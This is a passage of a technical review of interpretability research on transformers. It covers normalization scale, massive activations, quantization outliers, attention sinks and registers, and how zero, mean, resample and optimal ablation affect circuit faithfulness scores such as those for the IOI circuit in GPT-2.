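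Wei and colleagues compared the activations before and after 6-bit quantization using cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. Across twelve normalization steps, the similarity was between 93.3% and 98.6% with the gain and between 98.7% and 99.4% without it. Quantization barely changed the weights that absorbed the gain, with similarities of at least 99.90%. In RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, moving the gain raised 6-bit accuracy on a question-answering test from 62.1% to 78.6%, compared with 92.7% at full precision. The gain was a large part of the problem, but the remaining gap suggests that outliers also came from elsewhere. They note that separators and commas had especially extreme values, and they recovered more of the lost accuracy by clipping values that only a few tokens reach.

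The position of the normalization step may explain the opposite findings. In BERT, each normalization rescales the stream, so a coordinate stays large only if the gain restores it. In a model that normalizes a copy of the stream, a large value can persist by itself, and a small gain can keep it from dominating the next layer's input. Folding therefore makes outliers look smaller in BERT and larger in the models of Qiu and colleagues.

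### Treating the scale as a constant

After folding, the model still divides by the normalization scale. The code that runs after folding, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026), computes this scale for every token and lets users record it separately. Information is lost only when researchers also treat the scale as a constant.

Nanda recommended this with reservations. In his notes on folding, he guesses that the division mostly helps numerical stability and is "not used to do useful computation by the model", but adds that he "could easily be wrong". He says researchers can mostly treat the scale as a constant, because it applies to a token's whole vector and so hopefully matters little to any specific question. He makes an exception for a circuit whose output is a good fraction of the residual stream vector's length.

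Massive activations fall under this exception. In (100, 2, 2, 2), the first coordinate accounts for 99.9% of the squared length. Suppose a researcher records the scale of 50, keeps it fixed, and changes the large coordinate to 1. The calculation predicts that the other normalized coordinates will stay at 0.04, but they rise to 1.11 when the model recomputes the scale. Fixing the scale therefore hides the large value's effect on the other coordinates.

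At a position with a massive activation, a fixed scale is an excellent approximation for all components except those that produce the massive activation. Changing one of the 2s to 0 lowers the scale only from 50.03 to 50.02. The approximation is less accurate for the vector without the large value, where the same change lowers the scale from 1.80 to 1.50.

Researchers can make a larger error by ignoring the scale entirely and comparing raw residual stream vectors across tokens. The second coordinate is 2 in both example vectors, but the next layer receives 0.04 for one and 1.11 for the other. TransformerLens also has a warning about this and provides a function that applies each token's own scale.

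### Self-repair through the scale

The approximation also fails in places without massive activations. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied why ablating a head often changes the output less than expected. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, the amount that direct logit attribution assigns to the head. When later parts of the model compensate for the missing head, the logit changes by less than the direct effect. They call this self-repair, and had originally expected nearly all of it to come from later attention heads and MLP layers.

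If a head writes only to the final residual stream, there are no later layers to compensate. Let $S$ be the final normalization scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it. Dividing by the new scale multiplies everything by $S/S'$, so the logit changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the scale is constant, $S/S' = 1$ and the formula reduces to $\Delta\text{DE}$. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually shortens the residual stream vector, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the remaining contributions grow.

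Even a small change in scale matters, because the first term multiplies the entire logit. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. With a constant scale, ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5. If the scale shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit then falls by only 0.21, and a researcher would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

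Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, over a million tokens of text. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They had picked this head because it showed the effect well. Across the models they studied, they estimate that changes in the scale account for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. For another head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

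The paper notes that interpretability researchers often treat layer normalization as a technicality that they can approximate as linear or ignore. Its results show that the choice of ablation affects the normalization scale, which can change how important a head appears. Self-repair of this kind follows from the arithmetic of division, so the results do not show that the model relies on the scale for a purpose.

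### Whether models use the scale

Qiu and colleagues ran experiments that are more directly relevant to Nanda's doubt. They argue that outliers exist largely to shrink the other coordinates, as in the RMSNorm example. To test this, they trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and interfered with the mechanism in several ways.

They replaced normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, so that a large coordinate could no longer shrink the others. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but training was stable only at a much lower learning rate, and the final loss was 2.216 instead of 1.964. They also tried keeping normalization and capping the values in the residual stream. With a cap of 1,000, the loss rose by 0.006, and with a cap of 100 or less, training failed. Neither test isolates the effect of scale, because removing normalization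 also removes its other benefits for training, and capping the residual stream also disrupts attention sinks. When they reduced the sinks by adding a gate to the attention layers, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by 0.003.

Qiu and colleagues found clearer evidence with a third change, adding a learned multiplier for each coordinate before RMSNorm in a model that already had the gate. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly. In a larger model with the same change, the multiplier for one coordinate reached 7.19, while that coordinate's ordinary gain after normalization was only 0.06. Training had enlarged the coordinate before normalization and shrunk it afterwards, which makes sense if its main role is to set the scale that RMSNorm divides by. Unlike the ordinary gain, the multiplier can't be folded into the next weight matrix,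 because it changes that scale.

Other evidence against Nanda's guess comes from smaller models. The discussion of *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that a small network built around layer normalization can learn to recognise handwritten digits, so the operation can do real computation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes some neurons in GPT-2 that regulate the model's confidence by writing in directions that the unembedding ignores. Such writing can directly affect the logits only through the layer normalization scale. Although these neurons use layer normalization, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that every GPT-2 model can learn to work without it after some further training, with only a small increase in loss.

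## 2021 to 2023: engineers run into the large values

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups outside circuit research ran into these large values when something went wrong in comparing word vectors, compressing models, running chatbots on very long inputs or locating objects in images. Each time, a few extreme coordinates or a few heavily attended tokens caused the problem.

### Similarity scores that depend on one coordinate

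Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the average similarity between tokens. They used 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens and tested four models with 768 coordinates each. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97%. These few "rogue dimensions" produced the effect that had led earlier work to conclude that late layers make almost all words look alike.

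Many of them responded strongly to full stops or to position 0. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens at position 0 had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

As a remedy, Timkey and van Schijndel recommended standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The similarity scores then agreed better with human judgments in nearly every layer. Standardization also hides the large values from researchers who apply it routinely.

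They set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and found that the ones that dominated similarity had almost no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. They zeroed each coordinate by setting its gain and bias in layer normalization to zero. In GPT-2, this removes the coordinate from the next matrix's input, but its large value still counts towards the normalization scale. The test therefore did not measure any effect the coordinate has through the scale.

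### Outlier dimensions in 8-bit models

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to run large models with 8 bits per value instead of 16, which halves the memory they need. The usual method divides by the largest value and rounds to a whole number between −127 and 127:

$$x_{\text{int8}} = \text{round}\left(\frac{127 \, x}{\max |x|}\right)$$

Most coordinates in their models lay between −3.5 and 3.5. If no value is larger, the method has 255 levels for that range. A single value of 60 leaves only 15 levels for the same range, and any value with a magnitude below about 0.24 becomes zero.

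The damage from rounding appears as higher perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 12 equally likely tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the 14.59 of a 6.7-billion-parameter model rounded in the same way. Giving each token its own scale lowered the larger model's perplexity only to 16.49, because the same coordinates were extreme at most tokens.

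Dettmers and colleagues found these coordinates by looking for values of at least 6 that recurred in at least 25% of layers and 6% of positions. The threshold is far below the size of a massive activation, but it applies to the inputs of matrix multiplications, after layer normalization has rescaled the stream. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 such values, all in 6 coordinates. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of positions affected jumped from 35% to 75%, and ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at the same point. The change looked gradual when they plotted it against perplexity instead of model size.

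Setting these coordinates to zero, at most seven per model, raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%. Timkey and van Schijndel's seemingly contradictory result came from changing one coordinate in one late layer, whereas Dettmers and colleagues removed all the outliers and let the effects pass through the whole model.

Zeroing the outliers also made attention less concentrated. In the smallest GPT-2, only one coordinate met the criteria, yet zeroing it cut the average maximum attention weight from 45% to 19%. Most attention in this model goes to the first token, so the coordinate probably helps produce the attention sink, although the paper does not report which tokens lost attention. Circuit researchers were studying the same model at the time.

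The solution was to multiply the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits. Perplexity for the 13-billion-parameter model returned to 12.45, and the method worked for models of up to 175 billion parameters. (Wei and colleagues, working on BERT in the same year, moved the gain and clipped extreme values instead.)

The method may have spread faster than interest in the outliers. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, describes testing two pitches for the paper at a conference, one about compression and one about outliers that "radically change what transformers learn and how they function". Dettmers concluded that quantization research is like printers, which nobody cares about as long as they work.

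### Idle heads as a cause of outliers

Engineers could keep outliers in 16 bits without knowing why models have them. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, traced them to attention heads that make little or no update to a token's representation. In BERT, more than 97% of the outliers they recorded in two late layers were at separators, full stops and commas. The coordinate with the most outliers corresponded to a head that put almost all its attention on these tokens, whose value vectors were small, so the head added little. Clark and colleagues had proposed this no-op attention in 2019.

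Their explanation starts from softmax. To add nothing, a head needs weights close to zero on every informative token, and softmax weights only approach zero as the gap between scores widens. In the background example, a score of 6 on the first token left 2.4% of the attention on the other ten. A score of 12 would leave 0.006%, and no finite score would reduce it to zero. The scores depend on a normalized vector, and layer normalization shrinks large values, so an earlier MLP layer has to write a very large value to produce a wide gap. Because the weights never reach zero, training keeps widening the gap and the outliers keep growing.

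If this is right, models should have smaller outliers when their heads can add nothing in some other way. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two modifications. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1. One version replaces each weight $A$ with

$$\text{clip}(1.03A - 0.03,\; 0,\; 1)$$

so that any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. Gated attention keeps softmax but multiplies each head's output at each token by a learned number between 0 and 1. They trained BERT and a small version of OPT, an open model from Meta with a causal mask, from scratch with each modification:

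| Model | Attention | Perplexity before quantization | Largest activation | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |

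The BERT results are strong evidence for the explanation, because two quite different ways of letting heads do nothing each removed most of the outliers. The OPT results are mixed. Clipped softmax made 8-bit performance worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, the gate cut 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, but the same model scored 12.2 before quantization. The team did not train a larger model.

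Some later models have a built-in gate or learned sink. Qiu and colleagues found attention sinks and massive activations in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. They found much weaker sinks and no prominent massive activations in the gated Qwen3-Next, and neither sinks nor massive activations on the real tokens of GPT-OSS. All four models still had outlier dimensions. *OCGQuant* (2026) and *OffQ* (2026) both report that outliers still complicate compression to 4 bits.

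### Streaming models that lose their first tokens

When a language model generates text, it caches the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to drop the oldest tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can collapse as soon as the first tokens are dropped. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

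The first four tokens of a book have little bearing on the meaning of a passage thousands of tokens later. To check that their content did not matter, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, and perplexity was 5.60. The tokens mattered because of their positions, not their content. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks, the name now in general use.

They attributed the collapse to the softmax denominator, much of which comes from the first token. Removing the first token from the eleven-token example makes the idle head spread its attention evenly over the other ten, and the maximum length of the weighted sum rises from 0.12 to 1. Rescaling the rows of an attention plot uses the same calculation but leaves the model unchanged.

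The size of the effect varied between models:

| Model | No initial tokens | One initial token | Four initial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Only Llama-2-7B clearly needed more than one initial token in the cache. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because its developers added the BOS token before cutting the training text into chunks, so an essentially random token usually occupied position 0.

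StreamingLLM permanently keeps the first four tokens in the cache alongside the most recent ones. It remained stable over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the recent window for every new token. But it does not extend the model's memory. In a question-answering test, accuracy fell to zero once the relevant line had left the cache.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model with a learned sink token at the start of every training text. With only that token kept, the model reached a perplexity of 18.01, about the same as an ordinary model of the same size with two or four initial tokens kept. Without it, perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model without its initial tokens. The dedicated sink token therefore made the model depend much more on a single position, as Barbero and colleagues later found for the BOS token.

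In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested the softmax explanation more directly. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that does not force the attention weights to sum to one, and no sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

### High-norm patches in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. In 2023, researchers at Meta and Inria noticed that LOST, a method for locating objects without labelled examples, worked well with the image model DINO but badly with its successor, DINOv2. On one standard set of photographs, it located an object correctly in 61.9% of images with DINO and 35.3% with DINOv2.

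*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) compared the norms (lengths) of the patch vectors at the output of the two models. Most DINOv2 patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm patches were mostly in plain background areas, where they resembled their neighbours. They began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

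Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors to find out what information the vectors contained. The classifiers were worse at predicting a patch's position in the image from high-norm patches than from ordinary ones (22.8% accuracy against 41.7%), but far better at predicting what the whole image showed. When identifying types of aircraft, they were 79.1% accurate from a high-norm patch and 17.1% accurate from an ordinary one. The researchers concluded that the model overwrites uninformative patches and uses them to store information about the whole image.

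They therefore added a few "register" tokens to the input, which the model can use for storage and whose outputs go unused. After training with registers, the extreme norms appeared in the registers instead of the patches. LOST's score with DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, registers also removed the high-norm patches, but LOST's score fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. For that model, LOST used the value vectors, where the high-norm patches had not been visible even without registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later traced the high norms to particular neurons and moved them out of the image patches by editing those neurons' activations, without retraining.

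Xiao and colleagues considered registers analogous to attention sinks, and Bondarenko and colleagues had also found idle heads attending to background patches with small value vectors. The analogy is limited because an image patch can attend to every other patch and collect information from the whole image, while the first token of a causal language model cannot attend to the text that follows it.

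### Overall loss and matched prompts

Dettmers, Bondarenko, Xiao and their colleagues disturbed the large values by rounding them, zeroing them or dropping the tokens that carried attention sinks. They then measured loss on ordinary text, which rises after any serious damage, whichever behaviour is affected. Darcet and colleagues, and Timkey and van Schijndel, each started from a tool that gave poor results and looked at the raw vectors to find out why.

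Circuit studies typically compare two prompts that differ in a word or two, such as a sentence about Claire and Mary with the names exchanged, and measure how the model's preference between two answers changes. If both prompts begin with the BOS token, their activations at the first position are identical, so copying them from one prompt to the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on them. The comparison is designed to isolate the differences between the prompts, so it cancels whatever they share.

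The engineers' tests had the opposite weakness. Zeroing a large value also changes the normalization scale and the attention weights, so a big increase in loss shows that the model depends on the value but not what the value does. The model can depend on a value that carries no information about Claire or Mary. Sun, Chen and colleagues later tested this possibility by replacing massive activations with their averages.

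## 2022 to 2026: mean ablation as the test of a circuit

To show that a few attention heads perform a task, a researcher has to disable the rest of the model, and the result depends on what replaces the disabled parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) replaced them with their average activations. This test leaves everything at the first position in place. The circuit they found became the most studied one in any language model.

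### The indirect object identification circuit

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The sentence about Claire and Mary in the TransformerLens notebook is another example. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

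The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it stops the name mover heads from attending to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy the name to the output. The remaining heads support this process, take over when name mover heads are missing, or lower the score of the correct name.

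Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They also pointed out that zero is arbitrary and that later components might rely on a head's average output as an implicit bias term, a constant that the model adds regardless of the text. They chose what to ablate by head and token position, so they also ablated the circuit's 26 heads at positions where those heads have no role in it. They did not ablate the MLP layers, layer normalization or embeddings.

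The averages came from reference prompts that used the same 15 sentence templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so there is no correct answer. Wang and colleagues averaged each template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

Ablating everything outside the circuit in this way lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the full model's performance, which is its faithfulness score.

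A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. Faithfulness alone could not show which circuit was the better account, so Wang and colleagues also tested completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst cases found groups whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09. The model evidently uses something the circuit lacks. These tests also used mean ablation, so they could not reveal a missing constant.

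### Why constants cancel

Suppose a component's output on a prompt $x$ is $a(x) = c + d(x)$, where $c$ is the same on every prompt and $d(x)$ varies. Its average over the reference prompts is $\bar{a} = c + \bar{d}$. Zero ablation removes all of $c + d(x)$. Mean ablation changes the output by only

$$a(x) - \bar{a} = d(x) - \bar{d}$$

The constant cancels, however large it is. It also cancels in resample ablation, where the change is $d(x) - d(x')$ for some other prompt $x'$.

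For example, suppose a component adds 5 on every prompt and 1 more on prompts that contain the task. Its average over reference prompts without the task is 5. Its output on a task prompt is 6, so zero ablation changes the output by 6 and mean ablation changes it by 1. If the average were taken over task prompts, the mean would be 6 and mean ablation would change nothing. This is why Wang and colleagues used three different names in their reference prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the signal that a name is a repeat.

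Mean ablation replaces a constant output with itself, so the cancellation holds even if the rest of the model is nonlinear. In the IOI study, each template begins with a fixed word, such as "Then", "When" or "Friends", and the residual stream at the first position depends only on that word. Every head's output there equals its average for the template, so mean ablation leaves the first position unchanged, including its keys and values. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, GPT-2 has massive activations only at the starting token, so the test preserves all of them.

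The 26 heads can therefore still attend to an intact attention sink when they have nothing to match. Heads outside the circuit also keep adding the part of their output that is the same on every prompt, including any constant vector they copy from the first token. The 87% score includes any help the circuit gets from these constants, but cannot show how much they help.

### Massive activations set to zero or to their mean

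The experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues on massive activations, mentioned in the background, shows how far zero and mean ablation can disagree. They first measured how much activations vary across 100 text sequences. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation by magnitude averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0, about 6% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, it averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1%. For activations of median magnitude, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

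They then overwrote the massive activations at the layer where these first appear (layer 2 in the smaller model and layer 4 in the larger one) and ran the rest of the model normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
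|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

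Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so zeroing the values left neither model with any measurable ability. Zeroing just two values per text in LLaMA2-13B raised the average loss on WikiText (the logarithm of perplexity) from 1.59 to 8.65. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. A researcher who used only mean ablation would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the massive activations were unimportant.

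Mean ablation is, however, the right test of whether a component carries information about the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues also applied it to the register tokens that Darcet and colleagues had added to image models. They replaced every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, and classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models. This is evidence that registers don't store information about the particular image, or at least none that classification needs.

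*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the language experiment on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations. Setting these activations to their means was harmless in nearly every model, but the effect of zeroing them varied widely. Zeroing raised WikiText perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, and from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, the increase was at most 0.5%.

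The IOI circuit is in GPT-2, where the GPT-2 result suggests that the massive activations that mean ablation preserves may matter much less than in Llama models. However, Owen and colleagues zeroed the values at only one layer. In Phi-2 and OPT the values build up gradually over many layers, so later layers may have restored much of what the test removed, and the same could be true of GPT-2. When Dettmers and colleagues zeroed an outlier coordinate in the smallest GPT-2, attention became far less concentrated. It is therefore unclear how much the IOI circuit depends on its attention sink.

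### Averaging over positions

Mean ablation can also err in the opposite direction, by introducing large values where the model never had them. Suppose a component writes 3,000 into one coordinate at the first of ten positions and nothing into it at the other nine. If a researcher averages over prompts and positions together, the mean is 300, and the ablation writes 300 at all ten positions.

RMSNorm makes the damage worse than it may appear. Take a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, each with an ordinary value of 0.2 apart from what this component adds:

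| | Large coordinate before RMSNorm | Large coordinate after RMSNorm | Other coordinates after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position, original | 3,000 | 64.0 | 0.004 |
| First position, ablated | 300 | 63.9 | 0.04 |
| Other positions, original | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other positions, ablated | 300 | 63.9 | 0.04 |

The first position loses nine-tenths of its large value but looks almost the same to the next layer. The other nine positions now look like the first one, and their own content is more than 20 times smaller. A head that had one attention sink now has ten. The model would probably perform badly, and the researcher could mistake this for evidence that the component matters to the task.

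Averaging each position separately avoids the error, and Wang and colleagues did this within each template. Owen and colleagues averaged the massive activations at the first position separately from those at later positions because their magnitudes differ so much.

Averaging each position separately works less well when a massive activation can occur at different positions. In LLaMA2-7B, one occurs at the first full stop or line break. If the first full stop is at position 7 in only one of ten reference prompts, the mean at position 7 contains a tenth of the massive value. Matching templates prevent this by keeping the punctuation in the same place.

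### How the IOI score depends on the method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They also retested the IOI circuit with different ablation methods.

One choice was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge changes it for only one of them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it with nodes. Miller and colleagues report these effects on the score, which is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit keeps:

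| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| No distinction between token positions | Lower |
| More reference prompts | Steadily higher |
| Averaging the percentages of single prompts, instead of taking the percentage of the averages | Substantially higher |

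Miller and colleagues ablated edges and distinguished between token positions, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. The median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges, and so found a different algorithm, with another method.

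The number of reference prompts matters because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names. If the prompts are independent, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of their number. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, which leaves an error about 38% as large as that of a single prompt. Resample ablation uses only one prompt, which is consistent with its lower scores.

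The order of averaging matters because averaging per-prompt percentages gives extra weight to prompts on which the full model has only a slight preference. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

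Both kinds of average hide large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. So a circuit can match the model on average while overshooting it on some prompts and undershooting it on others.

These IOI tests used only mean and resample ablation, which both cancel any contribution that is constant across inputs. So although the scores varied widely, none of the tests measured what the first position contributes.

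Miller and colleagues did examine a constant in a much smaller model, built with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer. Because people wrote the program, researchers know which connections the model uses. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. For this, one head needs the characters' positions, which it receives through a direct edge from the input.

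Positions are the same in every text, so resample ablation of this edge replaces the information with an identical copy, and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested search algorithms based on resample ablation but counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, so the algorithms seemed to miss it. Miller and colleagues used resample ablation both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and applied all three algorithms to edges. All three then found the circuit perfectly.

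They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all should use zero ablation. Mean ablation preserves that behavior and tests only how the model chooses between the names.

### Optimal ablation

A different criticism of mean ablation is that the average may itself mislead the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm performance: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts information that is false or that conflicts with what other components provide.

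Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and one component carries the information about which is correct. Without that information, a well-calibrated model would give each answer a probability of 50%. But resample ablation might replace the component's output with its output from a prompt where the other answer is correct, and the model would then give the wrong answer a probability near 100%. The resulting loss would greatly overstate the effect of the missing information.

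To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Gradient descent adjusts $a$, starting from the mean. If everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared error, the mean would be the best constant. Softmax and layer normalization are not linear, so in a transformer the mean can be a poor choice.

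On the IOI task, optimal ablation of a head or MLP layer caused a median of 33.0% of the loss caused by mean ablation, 17.7% of that caused by resample ablation and 11.1% of that caused by zero ablation. About two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation therefore typically came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

Optimal ablation also made the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues look better. Under other ablation methods, a search algorithm found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than it, but under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson acknowledge that training the constants could also activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation among its circuit-finding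 methods.

Optimal ablation is no better than mean ablation at detecting constants. If a component always produces the same output, the best replacement is that output, so the measured loss is zero.

Li and Janson's version of zero ablation also sets a component's output to zero at every position except position 0. That position holds the same token in every text, and they consider it a "structural part of the architecture". Exempting it is reasonable for measuring what depends on the prompt, but it means that even their zero-ablation figures exclude the damage from erasing the attention sink at its source.

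### Zero and mean ablation side by side

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the two methods more broadly, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition and science questions. An automatic method scored every head and MLP layer on 1,000 examples of each task and selected the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples.

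Wang and colleagues had ablated everything outside their circuit, but Li and Subramani ablated the circuit itself and measured how much accuracy the model lost. They used zero ablation in their main experiments, then repeated them using mean ablation with a separate mean for each position. The accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

Under one of the paper's two scoring methods, zero-ablating a task's circuit removed on average 56% of the model's original accuracy beyond what ablating a random set of similar components removed. With mean ablation, it was 59%. The paper's main finding, that ablating a task's own circuit hurts the task only slightly more than ablating the circuits for other tasks, held with both kinds of ablation. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 with mean ablation.

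The choice between zero and mean ablation therefore made little difference to these conclusions. This doesn't contradict the results for massive activations, because the comparison covered only components whose output varies with the prompt. The selection method scores each component by multiplying the change in its output between a prompt and an altered version of the prompt by the gradient of the model's performance with respect to that output. A component whose output doesn't change scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

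An attention sink head can still pass this selection if its output varies enough. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP layers and three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of these heads sent 7.9 times more attention to the BOS token than to the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani regard this as preliminary evidence that the shared components perform general functions that many tasks need.

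Their mean ablation has a small flaw related to the example with ten positions. It affects only test prompts longer than every reference prompt. The extra positions in these prompts receive an average over all positions, including the first, so a large value at the first position would contribute to the replacement values at the end of the prompt.

### What the faithfulness score claims

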